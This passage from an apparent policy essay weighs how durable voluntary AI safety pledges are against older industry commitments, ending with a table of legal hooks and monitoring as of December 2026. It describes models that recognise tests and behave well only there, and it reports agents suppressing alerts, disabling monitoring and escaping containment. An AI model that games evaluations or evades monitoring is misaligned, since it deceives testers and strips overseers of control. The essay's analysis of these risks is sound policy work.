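AI tests become outdated quickly as models improve, whereas a pound of benzene released in 1990 is the same amount as a pound released in 2010. In April 2026 a model beat the UK institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time, and by December two models were routinely beating its hardest network. A test that separates safe models from dangerous ones this year may not do so next year, when every new model passes or every new model fails.

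Companies can also train models on a test, deliberately or by accident. If test questions appear in the training data, a model may answer them correctly without having the quality the test was meant to measure. Testers can keep their questions secret, but then outsiders have to trust the testers' account of what they asked.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Suppose model A cheats on 10% of real tasks but recognizes 80% of tests and behaves well on those. Its measured cheating rate would be 2%. Model B cheats on 4% of real tasks and never recognizes a test, so its measured rate would be 4%. A would look more honest in the published figures, although it cheats more than twice as often on real tasks.

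A factory's managers have to arrange any cheating on a pollution inspection, but an AI model might deceive its testers without anybody at the company wanting it to. According to the California complaint as described by Boone, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Emissions figures also have the advantage of describing something that has already happened. The worst harms that AI companies promise to prevent have not occurred, so companies can report only indirect evidence, such as test results and near misses. Experts may disagree about how that evidence relates to the danger.

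### Reasons the older cases may not apply

Frontier AI has few major developers. About a dozen companies had published safety frameworks by early 2026, compared with more than 1,200 that joined the 33/50 program. With so few, outsiders can read every framework and the companies can watch each other, much as the eight makers of PFOA could. This should make free riding easier to spot and pledges more durable.

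But companies in a small industry can also have more to lose by holding back. A food company that stops advertising to children loses some sales, while an AI company that pauses may lose its position to a rival within months. Having few firms makes monitoring easier, but it also makes companies more tempted to abandon the promises that would slow them down the most. A single refusal can also matter more, since one reckless developer could cause a disaster even if all the others behave well.

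The speed of change in AI mostly weakens pledges. Food companies had years to change their recipes, and most of their products stayed much the same from one year to the next. AI companies release new models every few months, so a test or threshold can be out of date before an auditor has checked it. California's register of auditors might not open for more than two years. But rapid change can also bring lawmakers back sooner. Federal pressure on AI companies partly returned within two years, whereas the online advertisers had about five years of relative quiet.

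The worst harms from AI are still hypothetical. Voters who have not seen a catastrophe may not push for laws to prevent one, and a company can always argue that its old limit was too cautious. The chemical industry, by contrast, adopted Responsible Care after thousands of people had died at Bhopal, so the older cases may make AI pledges look safer than they are. On the other hand, some AI promises that look diluted may reflect honest changes in what companies know about the risks. Revisions to a chemical company's pledge are easier to judge, because researchers can measure the pollution.

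The summer's escapes have made the danger more concrete. OpenAI asked for a stronger law within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, and California had passed its auditing laws by September. But if pressure to regulate depends on visible incidents, it may fade again in a year without any, even if the models have become more dangerous.

Employees of AI companies may be the strongest reason for optimism. Many AI researchers took their jobs because they feared what their industry might do, while few employees of cigarette makers or advertising networks did. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees warning of a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so a company has reason to listen to them. SB 53 also protects employees who speak up, but New York's final law does not.

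Staff concern did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, however. An employee can care deeply about safety and still believe that the world is better off if their company stays ahead. Concern among staff should help sustain safety research, disclosure and testing, but it will do less to sustain promises to slow down when employees hold that belief.

The safeguards behind each commitment were uneven as of December 2026:

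| Commitment | Legal hook | Outside monitoring | Public metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | SB 53; New York from January 2027; EU rules | Yearly audits under Illinois law; California's auditor register due by 2029 | None, though anyone can compare old and new texts |
| Pause or delay a dangerous model | EU code for companies that signed it; in California, only if the company's binding framework includes it | European Commission can restrict sales; US testers cannot block a release | None |
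| Test models for dangerous abilities | EU rules; SB 53 if the framework promises it | UK institute, METR and others, mostly with companies' consent | Some results, but tests soon go out of date |
| Keep models contained during testing | California's suit, still undecided; reach of EU rules disputed | METR's investigation after the July attack | Incident counts, which are incomplete |
| Report serious incidents | SB 53; New York from January 2027; EU rules | State offices and the European Commission | Anonymized yearly totals in California from 2027 |
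| Explain the risks of current models | Transparency reports under SB 53; Anthropic's fuller risk reports are voluntary | Independent review of Anthropic's reports only in narrow cases | No common scale |
| Make models honest | Deception law, if a company's claims are false | Gray Swan | Cheating rates since December 2026 |
| Protect model weights from theft | EU rules; SB 53 if the framework promises it | Little that the public can see | None |
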